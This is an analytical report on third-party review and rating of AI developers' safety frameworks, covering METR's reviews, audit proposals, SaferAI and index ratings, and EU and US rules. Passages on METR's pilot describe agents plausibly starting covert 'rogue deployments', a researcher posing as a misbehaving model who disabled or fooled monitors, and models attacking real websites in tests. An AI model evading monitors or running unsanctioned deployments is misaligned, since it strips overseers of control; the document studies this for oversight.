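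The survey's wording may also have swayed the answers. Anthropic introduced the survey as one of its main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and put the crucial question under a label about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees still gave a more worrying answer at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and later reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it received only summaries of the exchanges. If a company follows up only on worrying answers, any changes will tend to make the result more reassuring.

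One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a "no". Readers of the public report could not have found this mistake.

METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI could speed up progress dramatically without it, for example by doing all the engineering and running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other sciences without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see the case for it.

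METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low, and it would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone. It agreed in the end because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

Relying on evidence from months of public use is a fair way to assess a model that is already public, but it would not work for a release decision, which comes before that use. METR writes that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the problems "critical", meaning serious enough for it to reject the conclusion.

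### What changed after the review

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original assessed the report as it stood. In the updated version, METR dropped two objections because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" where it described the software improvements in the survey question. With those changes, METR had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it still objected to the reasoning. METR sensibly advises readers to use the original, because otherwise a company could make a review look milder by fixing the easy points before publication.

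The expected corrections would not have repaired the survey, because nobody can tell whether an answer of "less than 50%" meant 5% or 40%. A reviewer who had seen the questions beforehand could have fixed this problem quickly. METR has reviewed methods as well as conclusions. In October 2025, it published its recommendations on the experiments OpenAI used to assess the risks of gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, together with OpenAI's follow-up.

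Anthropic's August report included some of what METR had asked for, although it isn't clear that the review was the reason. According to Mowshowitz, the company introduced a test called CoBench, which measures how many of Anthropic's past technical problems a model can trace to their cause. Its best internal model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. A reviewer could rerun the test and dispute the 85%, so the test is far more useful than the survey. Anthropic also looked at automation in other fields, but some of that evidence was thin, such as the robotics estimate, which came from one interview.

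The review took nine weeks, from the first documents in March to publication on 8 May. In that time Anthropic gave its partners Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review does not cover. If models keep improving this quickly, a company may have already replaced a model by the time a careful review of it is published.

### A pilot with four companies

METR addresses this problem by assessing companies periodically instead of each model at its launch. In its plan for the project, METR (2025) proposed to examine the risk of losing control of AI at each company and combine the results into a public report on the industry. The first report came out in May 2026 and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says that METR also prepared a private report on each company.

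The four companies let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information, including how they used AI agents internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

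The most convincing part of this work was a direct test in which a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR therefore judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because a model has to do its hard thinking in written reasoning that monitors can read.

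That reassurance depends on the written reasoning being honest, and METR relied partly on the companies' word that they had not intentionally trained their models to make the reasoning look legible. That statement could be true even if training had affected the reasoning unintentionally. Mowshowitz's list of problems that Anthropic disclosed in August includes training that exposed its models' reasoning to pressure from grading.

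Reviewers also can't ask about a failure the company hasn't noticed. When Anthropic's biological weapons filters failed to run on some contractors' conversations, the setting that disabled the filters had also disabled logging. A reviewer could have read every relevant file without finding the gap. Finding it would have required a test, such as sending a forbidden request through the contractors' platform.

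The same difficulty arose with three incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real websites during tests. Anthropic found them only by reviewing 141,006 test runs after the events at OpenAI. In a follow-up letter, the office of Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these were the only incidents. An independent reviewer could search a random sample of the runs to get some idea of how many incidents Anthropic's own search had missed.

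Assessing a whole company suits METR's question because agents can cause trouble inside a company before anyone releases them. This approach works less well for benefit weighing, because a company can get a favorable verdict overall despite releasing one harmful model. A reviewer of benefits would still have to look at individual release decisions.

### Proposals for regular audits

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood, Sophie Williams and colleagues propose that an independent party assess whether a company is following its framework. They set out options for who does the review, what information the reviewer sees, how to judge compliance, what to publish, how the findings affect development and release, and when the review takes place. For each question they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach, so that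 a company can start small. They expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money, create security risks and sometimes damage a company's reputation.

A compliance review can be only as demanding as the framework it checks. A reviewer can measure a model against Meta's illustrative criterion of 80% safe answers on a biological test, but Google's clause on open release contains nothing to measure. Compliance reviews can even reward vagueness, because a company that promises little can easily comply.

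*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification of a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and a scale like this would be useful because "independently audited" could otherwise describe anything from a week of interviews to permanent access.

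METR's review of the automated research section would rank near the lower end of such a scale. METR worked from summaries of some of the most sensitive evidence, such as the follow-up conversations, and had to assume that Anthropic's summaries were accurate.

The levels describe how well an auditor has verified a claim, but a true, well-verified claim can still be unhelpful. Even an auditor with permanent access could not learn from it how large the benefits of a release have to be.

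### Who pays, and who grants access

Reviewers' independence depends partly on who pays them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid the firms auditing their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. In a two-year experiment, other factories had auditors who were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and the researchers had some of the readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

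Reviewers of AI safety frameworks could also be assigned at random and paid from a central fund. Follow-up checks would work for facts such as test scores and survey counts, but nobody can go back and measure the true probability of a catastrophe the way an inspector can measure smoke.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies. Donations provide most of its funding, and it refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies. But it accepts a significant amount of free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research. Independence is also expensive. Elizabeth Barnes of METR explains that safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how companies train their models, so METR has to hire people who could otherwise work for those companies and compete with them on pay.

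Access is a harder problem, because a reviewer who takes no money still needs the company's permission. For METR's review of the automated research section, Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information and, because the process was a pilot, a general right to veto publication. It used neither right. METR was free to say publicly that it was doing the review, so people would have noticed if the review had never been published. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact but not veto, and Anthropic's formal terms for external review already come close to that.

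A reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR's conclusion that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate is a good sign that METR wasn't lenient, but the public can't see when a company passes over one reviewer because it prefers another.

METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions help persuade companies to share information, but they also mean that few people, even within METR, can challenge the reviewers' judgement.

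The reviewer with the best access for the August report was an instance of Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos 5, so it was not independent. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began with a disclosure of Claude's conflict of interest. According to The Next Web, one criticism in it was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway. An outside organisation could make better use of this method by writing the questions itself and choosing another company's model, if Anthropic would let that model read its files.

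### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communication with METR, and added that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, all three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

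Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right, or whether each is partly right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what leaves the company, and if it can't trust its staff to follow the rules, it will probably show reviewers less. But reviewers often learn the most when someone mentions a problem they hadn't thought to ask about. If employees believe that a badly worded message to METR could get them fired, they will answer only what they are asked.

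Companies could reduce the danger by agreeing in writing, before a review begins, which employees may talk to the reviewer and what they may share without asking permission. METR and Anthropic had a simple arrangement of this kind, a shared channel where METR's team could discuss the confidential material with Anthropic's staff. If the rule were written down, an investigator could later establish whether an employee had broken it. The reviewer could also publish how many questions the company refused to answer.

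### What could an auditor sign?

Financial auditors work with similar access and conflicts of interest, but they have agreed standards. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly under a set of accounting rules. The opinion doesn't cover whether the company is well run or its shares are worth buying.

ISAE 3000, the international standard for formal assurance on subjects other than financial accounts, requires accountants to use suitable criteria. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and available to readers of the opinion. "The benefits justify the risks" is a conclusion with no criteria attached, so an accountant would have to decline the job or do something more limited, such as carrying out agreed checks and reporting the results without an opinion.

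An auditor of an AI developer could still sign some statements about benefit weighing.

| Statement | Could an auditor sign it? |
| --- | --- |
| The company wrote a risk-benefit determination, and the chief executive approved it on the stated date | Yes |
| The usage figures in it match the company's records | Yes, with access to the records |
| The company measured benefits and risks against the same baseline | Yes, if it recorded the baselines |
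| The estimated benefits exceed the estimated risks by the margin the company set in advance | Only if it set a margin and made both estimates |
| The benefits justify the risks | No |

The fourth statement would be the most valuable, and a reviewer could make it despite uncertainty about the future. Auditors regularly examine estimates that nobody can confirm yet, such as the losses a bank expects on its loans. They test the data and the method, ask whether the assumptions are reasonable, and compare earlier estimates with what happened. A reviewer could examine a developer's benefit estimates in the same way. For example, if a company expected its model to help fix certain software flaws, the reviewer could check a year later how many had been fixed. Checks on the risk estimates would remain much weaker, because developers have no record of catastrophes comparable to a bank's record of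 thousands of bad loans.

An auditor's statement that a company met its release criteria can mislead readers if the company wrote those criteria itself. A developer could decide that a release is acceptable whenever estimated benefits exceed half the estimated harm, meet that criterion, and advertise a clean audit. The auditor's opinion would be accurate, but many people would take it to mean that the release was a good idea. At a minimum, the auditor should print the criterion next to the opinion so that readers can see how low the standard was.

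## What do ratings of safety frameworks measure?

A rating applies the same outside criteria to every company's safety framework, unlike an audit against a company's own release criteria, and it needs no inside access. But raters mostly measure how fully a company has written down its risk management, and they pay very little attention to benefits. In the most detailed rating, by the non-profit SaferAI, only one criterion covers whether a developer weighs benefits against risk. It makes up less than 1% of the total score, and all twelve companies scored zero on it.

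### SaferAI's 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rates the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and some further from the frontier, such as Cohere and G42. The rating criteria come from a risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, which adapts the practices of older industries to AI.

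The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could cause harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company accepts, and which measurements would show that a model exceeds that amount.
- **Risk treatment** covers safeguards and the monitoring that shows whether they still work.
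- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

A company can get 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that covers it partially with few details gets 25%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two colleagues checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores and quoted relevant passages from the frameworks where it found them.

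### What the raters ask about risk tolerance

Five criteria deal with setting a risk tolerance. The shares in this table follow from SaferAI's published weights.

| What the framework should contain | Share of total score | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Risk tolerance is at least qualitatively defined for all risks" | 2.3% | 75% (Meta) |
| A tolerance that at least attaches probabilities to described scenarios | 2.3% | 10% (Magic, Meta, OpenAI) |
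| A tolerance expressed "fully quantitatively as a product of severity (quantitative) and probability (quantitative)" | 2.3% | 0% |
| "AI developers engage in public consultations or seek guidance from regulators where available" | 0.9% | 10% (Google) |
| A documented justification for "significant deviations from risk tolerance norms established in other industries" | 0.9% | 0% |

The last criterion gives cost-benefit analysis as an example of a justification. A developer that tolerates more risk than industries such as nuclear power or aviation should show "why benefits appropriately offset excess risk". This is close to a risk-benefit determination, and it usefully adds an outside reference point. For example, a developer that accepted a 1 in 100 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people would have to explain why it should be allowed 50 times the frequency that Britain's HSE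 proposes as the limit for a major industrial site.

The criterion is more lenient than practice in the industries it refers to. HSE almost never lets benefits justify a risk above its upper limit, but an AI developer could presumably get full marks for exceeding that limit if its analysis were good enough.

It also assumes that the company has stated a risk tolerance. None of the twelve companies gave one with a probability, so there was nothing to compare with a nuclear or aviation limit. The raters gave Anthropic, Google and Meta zeros for nearly the same reason: they found no evidence that the company had considered whether its approach departed from established norms. The zeros therefore show that nobody made the comparison, not that the companies ignore benefits.

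### How Anthropic got 34%

Anthropic came first with 34%. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and the total works out as follows:

1. On the three criteria for defining a tolerance, Anthropic got 25%, 0% and 0%, an average of 8%. The policy promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" without saying what those levels were, but its capability thresholds implied a rough limit.
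2. On the two criteria for how it set and justified the tolerance, it got 0% and 0%.
3. The definition counts for 80% and the process for 20%, so the score for setting a tolerance is 7%.
4. That score makes up 35% of risk analysis and evaluation. The other 65% is for turning the tolerance into thresholds and safeguards, where Anthropic got 29%. The dimension comes to 21%.
5. Anthropic got 26% on risk identification, 41% on risk treatment and 49% on governance. The average of the four dimensions is 34%.

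Anthropic thus ranked first with almost no credit for stating how much risk it accepts. Full marks on all five tolerance criteria would have raised its total only to about 42%. Full marks on the cost-benefit criterion alone would have added 0.9 points, roughly the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers interested in benefit weighing will therefore learn more from the individual scores than from the total.

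### The results, and how much the decimals matter

Anthropic scores highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scores lowest at 8%, and the median is 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, which Stelling and colleagues call the "peer ceiling".

An appendix to the paper still gives 35% for Anthropic and 52% for the ceiling, figures apparently left over from an earlier version. It also ranks Meta first on risk analysis and evaluation with 30%, while the main results rank OpenAI first with 28% and Meta second with 27%. Gaps of a point or two therefore mean very little. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

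The weights also affect close rankings. If governance counted for 15% instead of 25%, with the rest divided equally among the other three dimensions, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic by 33.0% to 32.3%. But no choice of weights could put Cohere above 12% or Anthropic below 21%, so the broad gap between their frameworks holds under any weighting, at least on SaferAI's criteria.

The ceiling is 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy many good governance practices from banks, power stations and airlines, while analysing AI risk may require methods that don't exist yet. No company has a practice that the others could copy to meet the cost-benefit criterion.

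The ceiling may also make good practice look easier than it is. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that the raters consider frontier developers. G42, for example, got 90% for its management risk committee, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google got 0%. Frontier companies could learn from these examples, but the raters point out that ambitious promises may be easier to publish for a company under less pressure to carry them out.

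### Grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than safety frameworks. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including current harms, whistleblowing and plans for controlling AI that surpasses people. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety benchmarks and news reports. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered.

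A panel of seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count within a domain. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the results across the six domains, one of which is safety frameworks.

Expert discretion lets a grader respond to something a checklist would miss, but it makes the result harder to check. Anyone can recalculate Anthropic's 34% rating from SaferAI, but outsiders can't recalculate the company's B- for safety frameworks in the index, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistency, and it publishes the evidence it gave the panel.

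Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), researchers at GovAI, proposed a third method in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. They set out criteria with grades from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), but didn't grade any companies. They suggested applying the rubric through surveys of outside researchers, a Delphi study by a panel, or a third-party audit.

| | SaferAI | AI Safety Index | GovAI rubric |
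| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges | Four SaferAI researchers | Seven outside experts | Outside researchers or an auditor |
| Main evidence | The published framework | Public documents, benchmarks, news and a company survey | The framework, plus whatever access the method provides |
| How scores combine | Fixed weights | Averages of experts' grades | Grades on seven criteria |
| Place of benefits | One criterion, worth 0.9% | None of the 37 indicators | Not among the key decisions it lists as examples |

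The GovAI rubric comes closest to letting graders consider benefits. One of its criteria concerns the evidence behind key decisions, such as the choice of risk thresholds and safeguards. If a company set a threshold partly because of expected benefits, a grader could reasonably ask for evidence of those benefits. But Alaga and colleagues warn that following all currently recommended practices may not be enough. The ideal framework might require companies to stop training frontier models until someone could formally verify that they were safe, in which case a company could get an A for following today's best practices and still fall far short of the ideal.

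Agreement between SaferAI and the index is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ratings would be, because the institute uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its framework indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The panel gave its own grades, but it could easily miss something that SaferAI overlooked.

### Little reward for weighing benefits openly

A company that admits to weighing benefits can score worse than one that doesn't mention them. Version 3.0 of Google's framework said the company balances "safety with innovation". Stelling and colleagues objected that Google gave no method for this, and they listed the passage, along with a new allowance for marginal risk, among the changes that lowered Google's score for defining a tolerance. The objection is fair, because a balance with no stated method doesn't limit anything. But Google scored 10% on that criterion, while OpenAI,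 which leaves benefits out of its written test for acceptable risk, scored 50%.

The raters were more favorable to Google's argument that stronger security for certain cyber capabilities wasn't worth the "costs to innovation". SaferAI gave the company 75% for its written security levels and praised it for explaining them, but gave no credit for the same explanation on the cost-benefit criterion.

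SaferAI gave Meta some credit for mentioning benefits. Meta scored 10% on the second tolerance criterion because it had written that it hoped to encourage research on "the quantification of risks and benefits". This added about 0.2 points to Meta's total.

SaferAI can defend its emphasis because it set out to compare AI developers with industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which mostly leave benefits out of their safety decisions. Someone who wants to know whether a framework limits risk also may not care how well it accounts for benefits. But several developers let benefits affect how much risk they accept, so a rating that barely examines those benefits misses part of what determines the limit.

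One indicator in the AI Safety Index is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company that had concluded that the benefits justified going ahead could lose marks for not endorsing the statement, however good its reasoning.

### Good documents and bad conduct

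SaferAI scores only what companies promise in their frameworks. In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model's tests and limits), although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI mentions this lapse but gave xAI 75% for its written commitment to report risks publicly. It also gave xAI 75% for protecting employees who raise concerns, and its summary calls xAI's overall safety culture "relatively strong". The index, which also looks at what companies do, gave xAI an F for governance and accountability and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The two ratings cover different periods, but the contrast is still a good reason not to treat a framework's score as a measure of safety.

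A rating can also be too low, because SaferAI would give a low score to a company with excellent internal procedures that it hasn't published. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices they think companies should document publicly. They see the risk of lawsuits over detailed promises as part of being accountable. They also point to California's SB 53, under which a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Such fines should make published promises a better guide to conduct, although companies may respond by promising less.

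The index measures conduct better, but still imperfectly. Its reviewers compared companies' whistleblowing policies with their records and found mismatches at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. But the institute can't independently verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough.

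### Writing for the raters

A company could raise its SaferAI score without making anyone safer. Suppose a developer announced that, for every kind of risk, it accepts a 20% chance per year of an event that kills 10,000 people. This limit would be appalling, but it would be quantitative and state both severity and probability, so it should satisfy all three criteria for defining a tolerance, which are worth 7% of the total score.

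Among the tolerance criteria, only the one on other industries' norms would lower the developer's score for such a lax limit, by at most 0.9 points. The limit might even raise its score on another criterion, for showing that its safeguards keep risk below its tolerance, because this is easy to show if the tolerance is enormous.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check only whether a framework describes a process, without judging the quality of that process. A company could set its capability thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, or hire incompetent auditors, and still score well. They say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether safeguards work. METR has had this kind of access in some of its reviews.

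SaferAI publishes the reasons for its scores, which gives some protection against companies inserting sentences just to earn marks. A critic could find the score that such a sentence affected and argue that the raters were too generous. Readers can also find the raters' own slips. In the summary, the raters praise Google DeepMind for its three named safety councils, but elsewhere in the paper they criticise Google for replacing those names with "appropriate governance function" in version 3.0.

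### Have ratings changed any framework?

Stelling and colleagues expect public ratings to encourage improvement, since companies care about their reputation with regulators and potential employees. Their evidence is thin, because none of the four works they cite is about AI developers. Two concern corporate responsibility and recruitment, one is about naming and shaming corporate offenders, and the fourth, a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian teenagers, was presumably cited by mistake.

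G42's framework is the clearest case of a rater influencing a framework, but SaferAI influenced it by helping to write it. SaferAI then ranked the framework third of twelve, with 24%. It discloses its contribution, but people who help to write a framework will naturally include the things they consider important, which are also the things they later score. A high mark from them is therefore weaker evidence of quality than the same mark from someone else.

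Other companies weakened their frameworks while SaferAI was rating them. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed many promises from "would" to "may". For example, it had said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain situations, and later said only that it "may" do so. Google removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI research, replacing a mention of progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate with a reference only to "historical rates". Both companies lost marks for changes like these.

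Praise didn't stop Meta from weakening a good commitment either. SaferAI praised Meta's commitment to halt development until it had sufficient controls, and its clear process for deciding this, as "highly commendable". But Meta's 2026 framework dropped "Stop" at the Critical level.

Meta also improved in some ways. SaferAI had criticised Meta's first framework for not mentioning loss of control, and the institute now lists Meta's provisions on that danger among the industry's constructive attempts. Meta also rose from sixth to fourth place in the index. It may have been responding to critics, but it was also revising its framework as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The ratings alone aren't enough to determine which of these led to the improvements.

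### The frameworks revised in 2026

The index is the better guide to the newer frameworks because SaferAI's paper scored older versions. This table covers the five companies that have published a framework and appear in both ratings.

| Company | SaferAI total | SaferAI score for setting a tolerance | Index grade for frameworks, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | C+ |
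| Meta | 21% | 22% | C- |
| Google | 20% | 4% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | D |

The index can't show whether the 2026 revisions improved or weakened these frameworks by SaferAI's standards, because it uses a different scale and different judges. Its panel made the familiar complaints that thresholds were rarely numerical and that companies lacked independent oversight with binding authority. Reviewers also objected that several companies had made their commitments to pause conditional on what competitors do. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

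Anthropic still got the best grade. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers credited the company with detailed definitions, risk tiers and threat models, as well as a Responsible Scaling Officer and outside reviews. The institute's summary of their comments doesn't mention Anthropic's new promise to explain whether benefits justify the risks.

By a rough estimate using SaferAI's weights, that promise would add little to Anthropic's score. If it earned Anthropic 25% on the cost-benefit criterion, the total would rise by about 0.2 points. The commitment to pause counts for 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic had scored 50% on it. If Anthropic's weaker commitment now scored 10%, the total would fall by 1.3 points, about six times the gain from the new promise.

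## Who should decide how much risk the benefits justify?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk their models' benefits justify. The European Union and California now make them write down how they manage severe risks, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. None of these rules specifies how much risk is acceptable or how much weight to give benefits. The US government has held back two companies' models but hasn't published the standard it applied.

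### The case for each decision maker

A developer has the best information about its model. It has tested the model for months and knows which safeguards it tried and rejected. Any outside body depends heavily on what the developer tells it, as the FAA depended on Boeing. The developer can also reverse a release within hours.

An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum (whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) could set one limit for all its members, which would help with a problem that no company can solve alone. The forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that a company that holds to a fixed limit may fall behind less careful rivals, while companies that count only marginal risk can cause "risk creep". If ten successive models each raise the risk of an attack by 5%, the risk ends up 63% higher, even though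 each increase seems small.

A regulator can bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement, and it can demand evidence and punish lies. It also earns nothing from a model's release. But governments aren't neutral, because they want economic growth, military uses of AI and a lead over other countries.

People who might die in a pandemic have a good claim to a say in how much pandemic risk to accept from a model, whether or not they are experts. Specialists can estimate the chance that a model contributes to a pandemic, but they aren't trained to judge how much of that risk is worth accepting for faster drug discovery.

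### Who gains and who pays

The usual argument against letting the developer decide is that the developer keeps much of the benefit while other people bear much of the risk. Let *B* be a release's total benefits and *H* its expected harm. The developer keeps a share *a* of the benefits and pays for a share *b* of the harm.

- The release is good for society if *B* > *H*.
- It is good for the developer if *a* × *B* > *b* × *H*.

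If a developer keeps 20% of the benefits of its releases and pays for 2% of the harm, it gains from any release whose expected harm is less than ten times its benefits.

A developer can also be too cautious. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. A developer that kept 2% of the benefits and paid for 10% of the harm would hold back a model whose benefits were four times its expected harm. Whether a developer is biased toward taking too much risk therefore depends on the ratio between the two shares, and large profits alone don't prove that it is.

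Lawsuits and lost customers may make a developer pay a reasonable share of the cost of ordinary harms such as fraud. They can't do this for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Even if a court held it responsible for all the damage its models caused, it could pay for less than a tenth of $10 trillion in damage, or less than a hundredth of $100 trillion. The case for an outside decision maker is therefore strongest for the largest risks, where the developer's own finances are the worst guide to how much risk is justified.

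### The EU's rules for accepting risk

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. It applies to makers of the most advanced models and concerns "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale ones such as help with biological weapons. A company that signs agrees to a sequence like this:

1. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level.
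2. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the total, is acceptable. It also has to justify that method.
3. It estimates the probability and severity of harm, and applies its criteria with a safety margin.
4. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, or restricts or withdraws the model, and assesses the risks again.
5. It gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted report by the time the model goes on the market.

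The margin has to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that attackers get around. Suppose a tier starts at 60% success on a set of hacking tasks, and earlier tests have underestimated models by up to 10 points. A company might then treat a score of 50% as reaching the tier. The Code leaves the size of the margin to the company.

In the report, the company must justify its conclusion in detail, describe how it made the decision, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. If one of these conditions occurs, the company must update the report. In its Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to document such conditions, in almost the same words as the Code.

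Companies still choose how much risk is acceptable, but they must do so in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this requirement critical because it prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance to suit a particular release. The protection is limited, however, because a company may revise its framework if it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. It can also express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", which can be interpreted in many ways.

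The Code's acceptance rules don't mention benefits. They set minimum requirements, so a company may include benefits in its criteria but doesn't have to. The Code comes closest to addressing benefits in a recital that encourages precise safeguards, such as ones that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

The Code also handles open release more cleanly than Google's framework does. A company's duty to protect a model's weights ends when it publishes them, so it doesn't need to justify dropping that protection by claiming that benefits outweigh risks. But the remaining risk must be acceptable once the weights are public, and safeguards must suit how the company distributes the model.

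Signing the Code is voluntary, but the obligations behind it in the EU's AI Act have been binding since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that violate them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

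The AI Office is the main body that can challenge a company's conclusion. It receives the report but doesn't have to approve it before release. If a company is acting in good faith, the office can accept a short interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The independent experts who led the drafting wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and worried that nobody there had the job of following the latest developments. Other outsiders see much less. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies should publish high-level summaries when needed to reduce risks.

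### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers have to describe their own thresholds and how they review their safeguards before deployment, but the law doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe above which a release is forbidden.

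New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned any release that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing it with the usefulness of the activity and the cost of making it safer. The ban could therefore have led judges to weigh a release's benefits against its risks, but it was dropped during negotiations with the governor.

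Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The audits start in 2028. Auditors could find that a company ignored its own method for weighing benefits, but only if it had one.

Companies can cover much of this with a single document. METR (2025) published a template framework that marks which passages derive from the EU Code and which from SB 53.

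| Rules | Must developers weigh benefits? | Who can challenge the result? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code | No, but they may include benefits in their criteria | The AI Office, backed by the Commission's power to fine |
| California, SB 53 | No, but they may | The attorney general, if a company breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, but they may | The attorney general, on similar grounds |
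| Illinois, SB 315 | No, but they may | The state and, from 2028, independent auditors, who can report problems |

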